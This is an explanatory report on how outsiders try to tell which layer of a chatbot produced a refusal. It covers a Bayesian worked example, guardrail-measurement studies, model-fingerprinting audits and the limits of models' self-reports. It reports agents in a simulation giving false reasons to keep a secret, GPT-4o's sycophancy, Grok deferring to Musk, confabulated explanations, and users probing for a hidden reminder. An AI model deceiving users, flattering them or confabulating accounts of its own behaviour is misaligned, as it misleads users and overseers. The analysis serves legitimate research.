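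The service in Yoshioka's post had marked the response "incomplete", which favours a filter, because a model that declines in a full sentence has finished its answer. OpenAI's current API reference gives four possible reasons for an incomplete response, including a content filter and a length limit. A filter that customers could not switch off therefore seems likelier to me than the model's training, but I can't be sure, because Yoshioka's program printed the reply and the status but not the field for the reason. When another customer had a similar problem in April 2026, the forum member Din (2026) blamed a "built-in, non-configurable safety layer", which could mean either a filter or the model's training.

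The guardrail may also belong to a company the user has never thought about. Skill Struck's *FAQ* explains why pupils' messages get flagged in its Chat for Schools, which uses Claude. Skill Struck first runs each message through OpenAI's moderation service, which tends to flag horror, death and monsters. Claude never receives a flagged message, though the pupil who wrote it would naturally blame Claude. The same message passes when a teacher tries it in Claude directly.

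Software between the developer and the model can change the labels too. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the stop reason as "content_filter" when one of Claude's classifiers declines a request, whereas Anthropic calls it "refusal". A researcher comparing logs from two tools might mistake one mechanism for two. Anthropic's own documents have also been inconsistent. Its billing guide for Claude Fable 5 says that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both produce the stop reason "refusal", but its table of refusal types lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. The guide describes an earlier version of the fallback feature, so the table is probably more accurate now.

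Repeating a request later doesn't remove the ambiguity, because guardrails can act differently even when the policy hasn't changed. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the service lets the answer through unfiltered and records an error in the response. Conversely, Anthropic tells developers that after a classifier refusal, further messages in the conversation will keep failing while the refused turn remains in the history. To the user, the chatbot seems to have become stricter about everything.

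A user can also get an error because of other people's requests. OpenAI may suspend an organisation's access to its cybersecurity models after repeated suspicious requests. If the organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover all of them, including those whose own requests were innocent.

Whether a guardrail applies can also depend on the interface through which a request arrives. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour by an AI agent and can stop the agent's work with a distinct error code. The monitor covers one of the company's developer interfaces but not an older one, Chat Completions, so the same model can be stopped in one product and continue in another.

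### A worked example with invented numbers

Clues like these change how likely each layer is to be the guardrail's location, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The calculation starts with the probability of each explanation before the clue and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the clue if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the explanation's new probability.

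Suppose the nursing student asks twice how much paracetamol damages the liver and gets the same refusal, word for word. Before seeing the repeat, the student put the chance that refusal training caused the refusal at 70%, a classifier at 20% and the system prompt at 10%. A classifier with a preset message would repeat itself nearly every time, so the likelihood of identical wording is 0.9 if a classifier caused the refusal. It is 0.1 for a trained model, which usually varies its wording, and 0.2 for a model following a system prompt. All of these numbers are invented.

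| Layer | Before the clue | Likelihood of a word-for-word repeat | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Classifier | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| System prompt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The repeated sentence has changed the classifier from an unlikely explanation into the most likely one. But suppose the company trained the model to use a stock phrase for overdose questions, so that a word-for-word repeat has a likelihood of 0.6 under training. The product for training rises to 0.42, and training is again the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 0.68. The classifier falls to 0.29 and the system prompt to 0.03.

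The student saw the same thing in both versions. The conclusions differ because of the model's habits, which only the company can measure. With these starting odds, training becomes a more probable explanation than the classifier once the likelihood for training passes about 0.26, and an outsider has no good way to tell whether the real figure is 0.1 or 0.6. Asking a third time wouldn't help much, since a model with a stock phrase would repeat it.

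A developer's signals can shift the probabilities a lot because they distinguish sharply between the layers. Suppose a documented classifier code appears 95% of the time when a classifier blocks a request, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If the code appears, the probability that a classifier was responsible rises from 0.2 to more than 0.99, and any reasonable change to the starting odds makes little difference. If it doesn't appear, that probability falls to about 0.01. Training is still seven times as likely as the system prompt, because the missing code doesn't help distinguish between them.

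The calculation also assumes that exactly one layer was responsible. In a real product, the classifier may block a question that the model would have refused anyway, and then it isn't obvious which layer to count as responsible.

### A guardrail's share of the refusals

Researchers who run the whole system themselves can at least count the refusals each part produced. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a classifier called WildGuard in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent harmful requests from a standard test set, 100 for each combination of model and type of disguise. When WildGuard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed sentence without running the model, so no refusal can come from both. The researchers counted exact matches to that sentence as the guardrail's blocks, and used another AI model to identify the tested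 model's own refusals among the remaining answers.

The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by the total of its blocks and the model's refusals, and the paper's title gives three values for it. The share was 0% when the harmful request sat in a part of the input that WildGuard does not read, so every refusal came from the model. It was 41% to 45% when WildGuard read the disguised requests as an attacker would send them. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The share was 99% when the evaluators gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguise, which cannot happen in a real product. In that setting, WildGuard blocked 98 out of 100 and the model refused about one.

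A results table would normally describe all three settings identically, as the same guardrail, models and requests. The evaluators' choice produced the highest figure, which made the guardrail look far more effective than it could be in use. Zhang and colleagues checked the released code of several other test programs and found that some store the disguised and plain requests side by side, where a researcher could easily pick the wrong one. They found no published result that had been inflated by this mistake.

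To measure what a guardrail achieves, one has to compare the system with and without it, not just count refusals. With no guardrail, between 39% and 60% of the disguised requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model and the disguise. With WildGuard checking the requests as sent, those shares fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of the requests, so it seems that many of those would not have led to a harmful answer anyway.

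An outsider who sees only a system's answers can tell little about which part of the system produced a refusal. In one comparison, the request was placed in a part of the input that text-only classifiers do not read. When InternVL3-8B was behind a classifier that did read that part, 100 of 100 responses were refusals, and the classifier produced 99 of them. Behind a text-only classifier, 91 were refusals, and the classifier produced none. Anyone who saw only the answers would have thought both guardrails worked well. The difference was visible with Pixtral-12B, a less cautious model. The classifier with full coverage cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while the two text-only classifiers left them at 59% and 61%.

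The text-only classifiers let these requests through because they received no input they could classify, not because they classified it wrongly. They also let through all 200 harmless requests that arrived by the same route. A guardrail can therefore be switched on and working but have no effect on a given request, and its owner may not notice if the model behind it refuses on its own.

People outside a company cannot repeat this count on a commercial chatbot. They can't be sure which sentences are preset, see what the classifier received, or switch it off to see how the model behaves alone. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on models they hosted themselves, partly to rule out a vendor's hidden filter as an explanation. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its API in another part of the study, the vendor's filter blocked so many of the attacks that there was little left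 to measure.

Outside inference can sometimes work, however. The paper cites Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who used outward signals alone to distinguish guardrail blocks from model refusals, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of blocks a method finds with the share of its finds that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The result is impressive, but calculating an F1 score requires knowing which responses were actually guardrail blocks, and for most chatbots only the company knows that.

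The exact percentages also matter less than the large change in them. They come from one classifier, two fairly small models and a set of requests designed to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 20 further combinations but warn against assuming the evaluation effect is the same size elsewhere. A classifier could produce a quite different share of the refusals among ordinary questions, such as the nursing student's.

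### Tests for a silent change of model

When a guardrail routes a request to another model, the user may notice a change in tone, as can happen with ChatGPT's router. But a new system prompt or an update to the same model can have the same effect. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) compares more systematic tests that researchers use.

Some tests track one service over time. Stability Monitor, for example, looks for shifts in the overall pattern of a model's outputs and flags when they occur. It doesn't identify the new model, or even establish that there is one. Other tests compare a service with a known reference, for instance by checking whether it gives one-word answers in the same proportions as the model its provider claims to be running. These tests need a trustworthy sample of the genuine model's outputs and a provider that isn't trying to disguise the service.

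Xi cites an audit of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to sell access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of fingerprint checks failed, meaning that the answers didn't match the expected model's. The service may have substituted another model, but an altered configuration or a mistake by the test could also cause a failure. The figure doesn't measure how often the AI companies themselves switch models.

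Xi's own method uses token counts, which are harder to disguise than style. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different families of models split the same text differently. An API usually reports how many tokens it received. If two services use the same tokenizer, the program that splits the text, their counts should differ by the same amount for any text. That difference comes from the hidden instructions that one service adds and the other doesn't. A count can therefore hint at the length of a hidden system prompt, but it doesn't reveal the content.

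The method was tested in practice in August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on the platform OpenRouter without a maker's name. Users had tried roughly 300 times to make it identify itself, without getting a credible answer. On 23 August, Xi measured a constant difference of 75 tokens between Ox Alpha and models in the GLM-5 family, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Together with the model's published settings, this pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

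Short texts alone would have misled Xi, because five candidate models seemed to match on three brief questions and only two of them belonged to the right family. Adding longer passages to the comparison ruled out the other three. Even the full test identifies only a model's family, not its version, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a tokenizer. It also depends on the platform reporting token counts accurately. Asking the model what it is would not be a reliable substitute, since some copies from the same family have called themselves Claude.

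Xi's protocol sensibly lets an auditor conclude "cannot attribute", and one model in the collection had stayed anonymous for more than eight months. The evidence for the method as a whole is thin, because Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi ran every stage before the maker revealed the model's identity. The ten earlier releases in the paper test only whether an anonymous model's published settings matched those of the model it turned out to be.

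These tests have a more basic limitation for finding guardrails, because they measure which model answers ordinary sentences, and a safeguard's fallback applies only to requests that a classifier flags. A service could pass such a test every day and still send a question about overdoses to a different model. If a test does detect a switch, the cause might be a safeguard, a shortage of computing power, an attempt to save money or a routine update, any of which could produce the same result.

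## Asking the chatbot to explain its own guardrails

Many users ask the chatbot why it refused. It nearly always gives a reason, and it sounds equally confident whether or not the model had any information about the cause.

### Where an explanation can come from

The true reason for a refusal may be in the model's context, which is all the text that the scaffolding puts into its input. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 allows Claude to explain that work on malicious code is "not currently permitted in claude.ai even for legitimate purposes". A programmer who asks why Claude won't write a virus and gets that answer has learned about a real rule.

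A model also learns statements about itself in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model", the usual design for chatbots, without examining its own workings. Similarly, the statement "I'm trained to be careful with questions about overdoses" is probably true of most commercial chatbots, so it gives the nursing student little evidence about this particular refusal.

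Sometimes the reply is a guess based on the question. When a student asks "Did a filter catch the word 'overdose'?", the question already contains a plausible answer, and the model can just agree. Researchers call a fluent explanation given without access to the real cause a confabulation. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people doing the same thing.

The model may also have instructions not to explain a refusal. The Sonic example that Willison tested comes with a note that Claude declines "without explaining what made it recognizable". A parent who asks how Claude recognized Sonic may therefore get a vague answer.

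An AI system told to keep something private can give false reasons instead of staying silent. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where AI agents assigned their users to tasks over Slack. Two users had privately refused to work with a colleague because of harassment, and the agent chairing the discussion kept pressing for reasons. The system prompt told every agent not to reveal or hint at private matters. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 made false claims or presented some other true consideration as the real reason, although nobody had told them to deceive. About 71% of agents disclosed the secret when they had no confidentiality instruction, 29% with the standard one and 1% with a stricter one. These rates don't carry over to guardrails, because the secret belonged to a person and the chair made it hard to stay silent. Still, a user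 who keeps asking why puts a chatbot in a rather similar position.

### Why the model can't see a classifier

A classifier normally sends its verdict to the scaffolding, not to the main model. If it blocks the student's question, the main model may never process the question. If it blocks the answer, the main model has already written the answer and receives no information about the block.

The student then types "Why did you block that?" The model receives whatever the scaffolding has kept of the conversation, perhaps the original question followed by a preset refusal in place of the model's own answer. If nothing marks the refusal as coming from another program, the model is likely to explain it as its own decision.

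Models can sometimes disown words they didn't write. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, replaced Claude Opus 4.1's reply with the word "bread" where it made no sense, and on the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. A preset refusal to a question about overdoses would probably be harder to disown than an out-of-place "bread", since the model might well have written that refusal itself.

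After a fallback, the model that explains the refusal may not be the one that first received the question. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) is an Indonesian-language page with the prompts in English. In a November version included there, Anthropic tells the model that people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages in which the assistant claims to be another model may be accurate. Anthropic presumably added this because the model can't reliably detect a switch itself.

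The reminders listed in Opus 4.7's prompt are an exception, because the model reads them and could in principle repeat them.

### The suspected ethics reminder in Claude Opus 4.7

In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, the blogger usize (2026) describes trying to catch an ethics reminder in May by sending Claude Opus 4.7 the words "How are you?" spelled backwards, hoping the odd-looking text would trip an automated check. The app displayed the model's "thinking", the working text it produces before an answer, in which Claude had written, "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here."

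In the next message usize asked about this, and Claude replied that there was no ethics alert. A second session went the same way. When usize sent back a screenshot of the thinking, Claude answered "Ah, got me! :D" and talked about the reminders in its system prompt, then began to suggest that it had hallucinated the whole thing. usize sent more unusual characters and asked Claude to repeat the reminder word for word. Claude's thinking now indicated that the reminder included an instruction not to make users aware of it. usize told Claude that it had leaked part of the reminder, and the chat ended. From then on, similar tests switched usize from Opus 4.7 to the older Sonnet 4.

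Anthropic's published prompts confirm that the name "ethics_reminder" and the general mechanism are real. The April version, the latest at the time, lists it as one of the six reminders, and the November version still does. Neither version includes the reminder's wording or an instruction for Claude to hide it.

The prompts also weaken one of usize's better arguments. In the LessWrong version of *The first rule of ethics reminders*, the blogger stresses that the reminder came up in Claude's thinking before anyone had asked about it, writing "I didn't prime it." But if the chat used the published prompt, Anthropic had already primed Claude by giving it the reminder's name and telling it that a classifier might trigger one. Backwards text looks like something a classifier would flag, so Claude could have written that first sentence without receiving a reminder.

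The exchange has several possible explanations. Anthropic's software may have added a reminder with an instruction to keep it secret, which Claude followed. Or the software may have attached the reminder to a single message and then dropped it, in which case Claude's later denial was accurate about the text it had at that point. Claude may also have made up the whole episode from a name in its prompt and usize's increasingly specific questions. Or the reminder may have been real and the secrecy rule invented. That rule has the weakest support, because the evidence for it is a remark Claude produced just after usize asked for the reminder's contents.

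The blogger thought of the right control, which was to ask Claude about a "reversed text reminder" that almost certainly doesn't exist. If Claude had confirmed that one too, confabulation would have become the most likely explanation. The switch to Sonnet 4 prevented the test. When Claude read a draft of the post, its thinking again treated the original reminder as real, but this couldn't replace the control because the draft had already described the reminder. The LessWrong version describes the work as exploratory, with one account and no controlled replication, and says confabulation remains a serious possibility.

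The blogger's claim that the surrounding system ended the chat and changed the model is better supported. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* offers Sonnet 4 as a way to continue after a block, and warns that overly complex instructions may resemble attempts at obfuscation. The article is about a different model, but scrambled text and a demand for hidden instructions could plausibly trigger a similar filter in Opus 4.7, whether or not the ethics reminder had ever appeared. The repeated downgrades also don't require the security flag that usize suspected was on the account, since every later test used the same sort of request.

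### Eighty-six turns with "Model-Z"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, December 2025) is a more ambitious attempt to learn about guardrails through conversation. It analyses an 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial chatbot, which it calls Model-Z. The chatbot readily assessed other companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own maker, saying it lacked the function or the internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", meaning that training has made the model withhold analysis it is able to produce. The term is based on learned helplessness, in which someone stops trying after repeated bad events they couldn't control.

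The best evidence in the paper is the difference in how the chatbot treated the two subjects, which doesn't depend on anything it wrote about itself. The comparison is loose, though, because Lee's main examples of normal performance come from turns 14 to 16, about a hiring start-up in Korea, while the main refusals come from turn 40 onwards, so the subject and the stage of the conversation changed together. Some of the refusals are also hard to recognise as such. In the quotations from turn 40, the chatbot agrees that it is "completely natural" for the user to feel pushed towards the company's API, though Lee reports that it also declined to judge its maker's commercial motives.

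Lee relies heavily on the chatbot's own statements to explain the pattern. At turn 48, the chatbot said that its behaviour looked inconsistent and attributed this to certain keywords activating different modes. Lee takes this as a sign of a policy about the maker. Later in the paper, however, Lee treats the fact that the chatbot sometimes admitted the inconsistency as a reason to doubt that a keyword filter was responsible, even though the chatbot's own explanation was close to that.

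The chatbot's most dramatic statements come from turn 80, where it described "a tool for gaslighting all of humanity" that seeks reliance instead of trust. Lee calls this self-evaluation "the key clue" for reading the refusals as if they served a goal. But Lee had deliberately pressured the chatbot by repeatedly pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations. Lee had also recast the chatbot as a fictional entity and asked what purpose that entity's behaviour implied. At turn 84, Lee got it to accept as a rule of the conversation that the fictional entity and the real chatbot were the same. A language model that goes along with a user's theory for this long could produce such statements whatever its actual rules are.

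The paper's mathematics doesn't add independent evidence. Lee defines a gap G = A − C, where A is the pressure from safety rules and C is the model's competence. The underlying tendency to refuse is 1/(1 + e^(−βG)), an S-shaped curve that rises with G at a steepness set by β. Lee didn't measure A or C but estimated G from the labels on the turns. One label marked talk about the model's own role, and Lee chose a smoothing setting that gave those turns an average predicted probability of about 0.5 for that label. Lee then interprets these probabilities as consistent with a model close to a transition, but they largely result from the chosen setting.

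Lee acknowledges much of this, describing the paper as exploratory and the smoothing choice as interpretive, and disclaiming any causal conclusion about training or internal policies. Outsiders can examine only 18 of the turns, in edited translation, because the full transcript is confidential.

The refusals could also come from an ordinary instruction in the system prompt, in which case the model needn't have learned any incapacity. In Opus 4.7's April prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it lacks access to documentation about Anthropic's products and should send people elsewhere with many questions about them. Lee doesn't identify Model-Z, but a similar instruction could make any chatbot claim to lack documents only about its own maker.

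### How accurate self-reports are in experiments

Researchers can run experiments that compare a model's report with something they already know. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused.

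| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

The overall scores are high mainly because most of the requests were easy to predict. A question that is sometimes refused and sometimes answered, as the nursing student's might be, belongs in the middle columns, where the models' predictions were wrong between a fifth and nearly half of the time. Llama did poorly on harmless requests because it predicted far more refusals than it made. The models' stated confidence was only sometimes useful for spotting wrong predictions. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the top confidence rating,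 but GPT-5.2 gave that rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

A correct prediction doesn't explain a refusal, either. A model could predict its refusals from general patterns in what chatbots refuse, as a regular user could, without any access to its own internal workings.

Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat, but the reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 answers from 12 reasoning models in which a hint had influenced the result. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures depend partly on the grader. A different grading method raised the top model's rate to 97.6% and lowered another's from 81.0% to 71.9%. If a hidden instruction works like a hint, reasoning that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that none was there.

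Lindsey ran a harder test, of whether a model can report on its own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model while it ran, and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate close to zero, so a report of an injected thought was quite informative in this set-up, but the lack of one wasn't. The same paper cites work by Rivera and Africa in which extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the further details they gave about the experience.

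Similar edits can make a model misreport its own instructions. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked six open models for a haiku on one subject while injecting the internal pattern for another, then asked them to quote the request word for word. In 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject, they quoted the injected subject, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Warnings that named the true subject rarely helped. One model, told that the user had asked about a quark, reasoned that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", and wrote about antibiotics.

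Lindsey got a more encouraging result with Claude models, which could still copy out their input while reporting an injected concept. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Ou used smaller models and injected the concepts differently. Neither result applies directly to a refusal that comes from a system prompt or a classifier, because those don't edit the model's internal activity. A steering vector does, so a model with that kind of guardrail could give a false answer even when asked to quote its instructions exactly.

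### When a self-report is useful evidence

A self-report is most useful when someone can match it to text the company has published. According to usize, Claude readily disclosed that its system prompt mentions an "ethics_reminder", and anyone can look that up in the published prompt. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, written in the voice of an AI companion, describes instructions that Anthropic silently adds to the end of a user's message. The published prompt confirms that too. But the companion's claim to have seen these instructions adds very little evidence, because the description could have come from the web or from its human co-author.

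A match between a chatbot's answer and its published prompt is stronger evidence if the model couldn't have got the words anywhere else. Opus 4.7's prompt gives January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, and the first published version is dated 16 April. If Claude recited a sentence that was new in that version, with web search off and no hint from the user, the sentence almost certainly came from its context. A vague remark about having "ethics rules" would be much weaker evidence.

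The answer also depends on how the user asks. An open question in a new conversation gives the model less to agree with than "Is there a hidden ethics filter?" Repeating the open question in several new conversations is better than arguing in one. Asking about an invented mechanism in the same way gives some idea of how easily the model agrees. Even consistent answers could come from the model's training rather than from hidden text.

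A chatbot's account of its instructions may differ from the published prompt without being made up, since Anthropic leaves some versions of its prompts unpublished. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations, its answer described several attempts to redirect the person, then a clear warning, then ending the chat. The published prompt for the previous model called for a single warning. The resemblance makes the newer account believable, but outsiders can't check the extra steps.

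When the guardrail is a separate classifier, the app's notices and the error codes a developer receives are better evidence than anything the model writes about it. The model's claims about the company's motive are weaker still, unless its context states one. Willison publishes summaries of changes to Claude's prompts and has GPT-5.6 Luna write them, partly because it is cheap but mainly because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

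## Users' theories checked against later disclosures

Companies sometimes find out what changed their chatbot's behaviour and publish the answer, usually in a post-mortem (an engineering report on a fault). Some also release a model's weights, so anyone can run the model without the company's app. Both make it possible to check what people believed at the time.

Seven cases between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough to check users' theories against later disclosures. Only two, DALL-E 2 and DeepSeek, involve guardrails that a company built on purpose. The other five involve changes in tone, topic or quality, but the people who noticed them, like people who meet a refusal, had to guess which part of the system was responsible.

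### Extra words in DALL-E 2's prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would produce images of people who "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It said only that the technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, such as a firefighter. In the company's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

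Some users suspected that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts and tested this by leaving sentences unfinished. Andy Baio asked DALL-E 2 for "a sign that spells", and it returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

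The test works because any words that the software adds to the end of the prompt become the text of the sign. If OpenAI had only retrained the model on more varied pictures, the people in the images would have changed, but there would have been no particular reason for "Asian" to appear on the sign. Few outside tests distinguish so clearly between a change to the model and a change to the software around it. OpenAI's phrase "at the system level" fits the result, but its announcement doesn't mention added words, so the evidence for where the change was made comes mainly from the users. They hardly had to guess the motive, because OpenAI had announced it.

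### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that ChatGPT praised everything they wrote. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that by Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model was "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

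Users were right that something had changed, but the most popular explanation, that the system prompt was responsible, was wrong. A well-known jailbreaker had extracted the system prompts from before and after Sunday's fix, and Willison (2025) compared them. The old prompt had an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one had an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin had also written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The fix also seemed to help, so the case against the prompt was strong, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported the prompt as a possible cause.

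OpenAI later confirmed that the sentence was not to blame, as Willison noted in an update. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the flattery began. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, traced the problem to training, during which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and added that ChatGPT's memory of past chats made the flattery worse in some cases.

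The Sunday fix therefore reduced a problem that the prompt hadn't caused. A company can offset a fault in a slow-changing layer by adjusting one that it can change quickly, so a remedy doesn't always reveal the cause. People often infer the cause from the remedy anyway, as they did when rewritten prompts seemed to prove that there was a list of banned words.

OpenAI had also given outsiders little information. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Even after the correction was published, a Glitchwire article summarising OpenAI's post still said that the company had updated the system message on 25 April.

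A year later, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick drew a better conclusion from a similar clue. OpenAI had published the prompt for its coding agent Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt twice told GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. In a post quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), Mollick reasoned that companies keep system prompts short, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI then confirmed that the habit came from a reward signal in training, connected with a "Nerdy" personality option. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and it added the prompt instruction as a patch.

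A prohibition in a prompt often shows what the model does without it. An encouragement, such as an instruction to match the user's vibe, is harder to interpret. If it was in the prompt long before the behaviour began, it can't be the whole cause.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In one case, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

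The obvious theory was that someone had told Grok to raise the subject. Grok's own answers conflicted, so they couldn't settle the question. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. According to eWeek, when CNBC asked, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss such things.

The pattern of the replies was better evidence, because an instruction in the system prompt is part of the input to every conversation and so can affect even an answer about baseball. Its effects can also start and stop within hours, unlike behavior learned in training. xAI confirmed the theory on 15 May in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. The company said that at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

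Users correctly identified the layer where the change was made, but the motive is still unknown. Gizmodo hinted at one suspect when it wrote "It's a real mystery who tinkered with Grok", and SpaceDaily noted that Musk had accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

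An "unauthorized" change is one that breached procedure. It could equally have been made by a junior employee with a grievance or a senior person who ignored the rules. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, so readers had some reason to want a fuller explanation. The company did promise to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock.

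### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Two months later, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on the first attempt. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported. The Decoder reported the same kind of search for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

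The behavior was easy to detect because Grok 4's searches appeared on the screen. Grok 4 readily repeated its system prompt when asked, and observers found no instruction in it to follow the owner, though a hidden instruction had been the natural guess about where the behavior came from.

They then came up with two subtler theories. The prompt did tell Grok to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, and in the discussion *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, a user called balooga wondered whether Grok sometimes misread "stakeholders". Willison, quoted in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, guessed that nobody had told Grok to look up Musk's views. He thought that because the model "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, its reasoning often leads to Musk's opinion when somebody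 asks for its own.

xAI's explanation a few days later was close to Willison's. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company wrote that Grok reasons that it has no opinions as an AI, and then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The new text also stated that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports. That is useful evidence about location, since a company that blamed only the prompt would have no need to fix the model.

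balooga's theory could still be partly right. The model needed a search tool to find Musk's posts, and the sentence about stakeholders may have encouraged it to search in the first place. To find out, xAI could have removed that sentence, left everything else alone and counted the searches for Musk. If it did this, it didn't publish the result.

The theory that xAI deliberately made Grok defer to Musk has little support. Nobody found an instruction to defer to him, and xAI disowned the behaviour. But outsiders can't inspect Grok's training, so they can't tell whether it encouraged deference, by design or by accident.

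### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. Some suspected that Anthropic was quietly weakening the model at busy times to save computing power. Anthropic denied this twice while explaining what had gone wrong.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that on 9 September the company announced it had found and fixed two bugs. One had affected a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August and had become worse from 29 August. The other had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's full post-mortem, published on 17 September, covered three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them as follows.

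- Anthropic's software sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. At the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- A misconfiguration on one type of server corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next words. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

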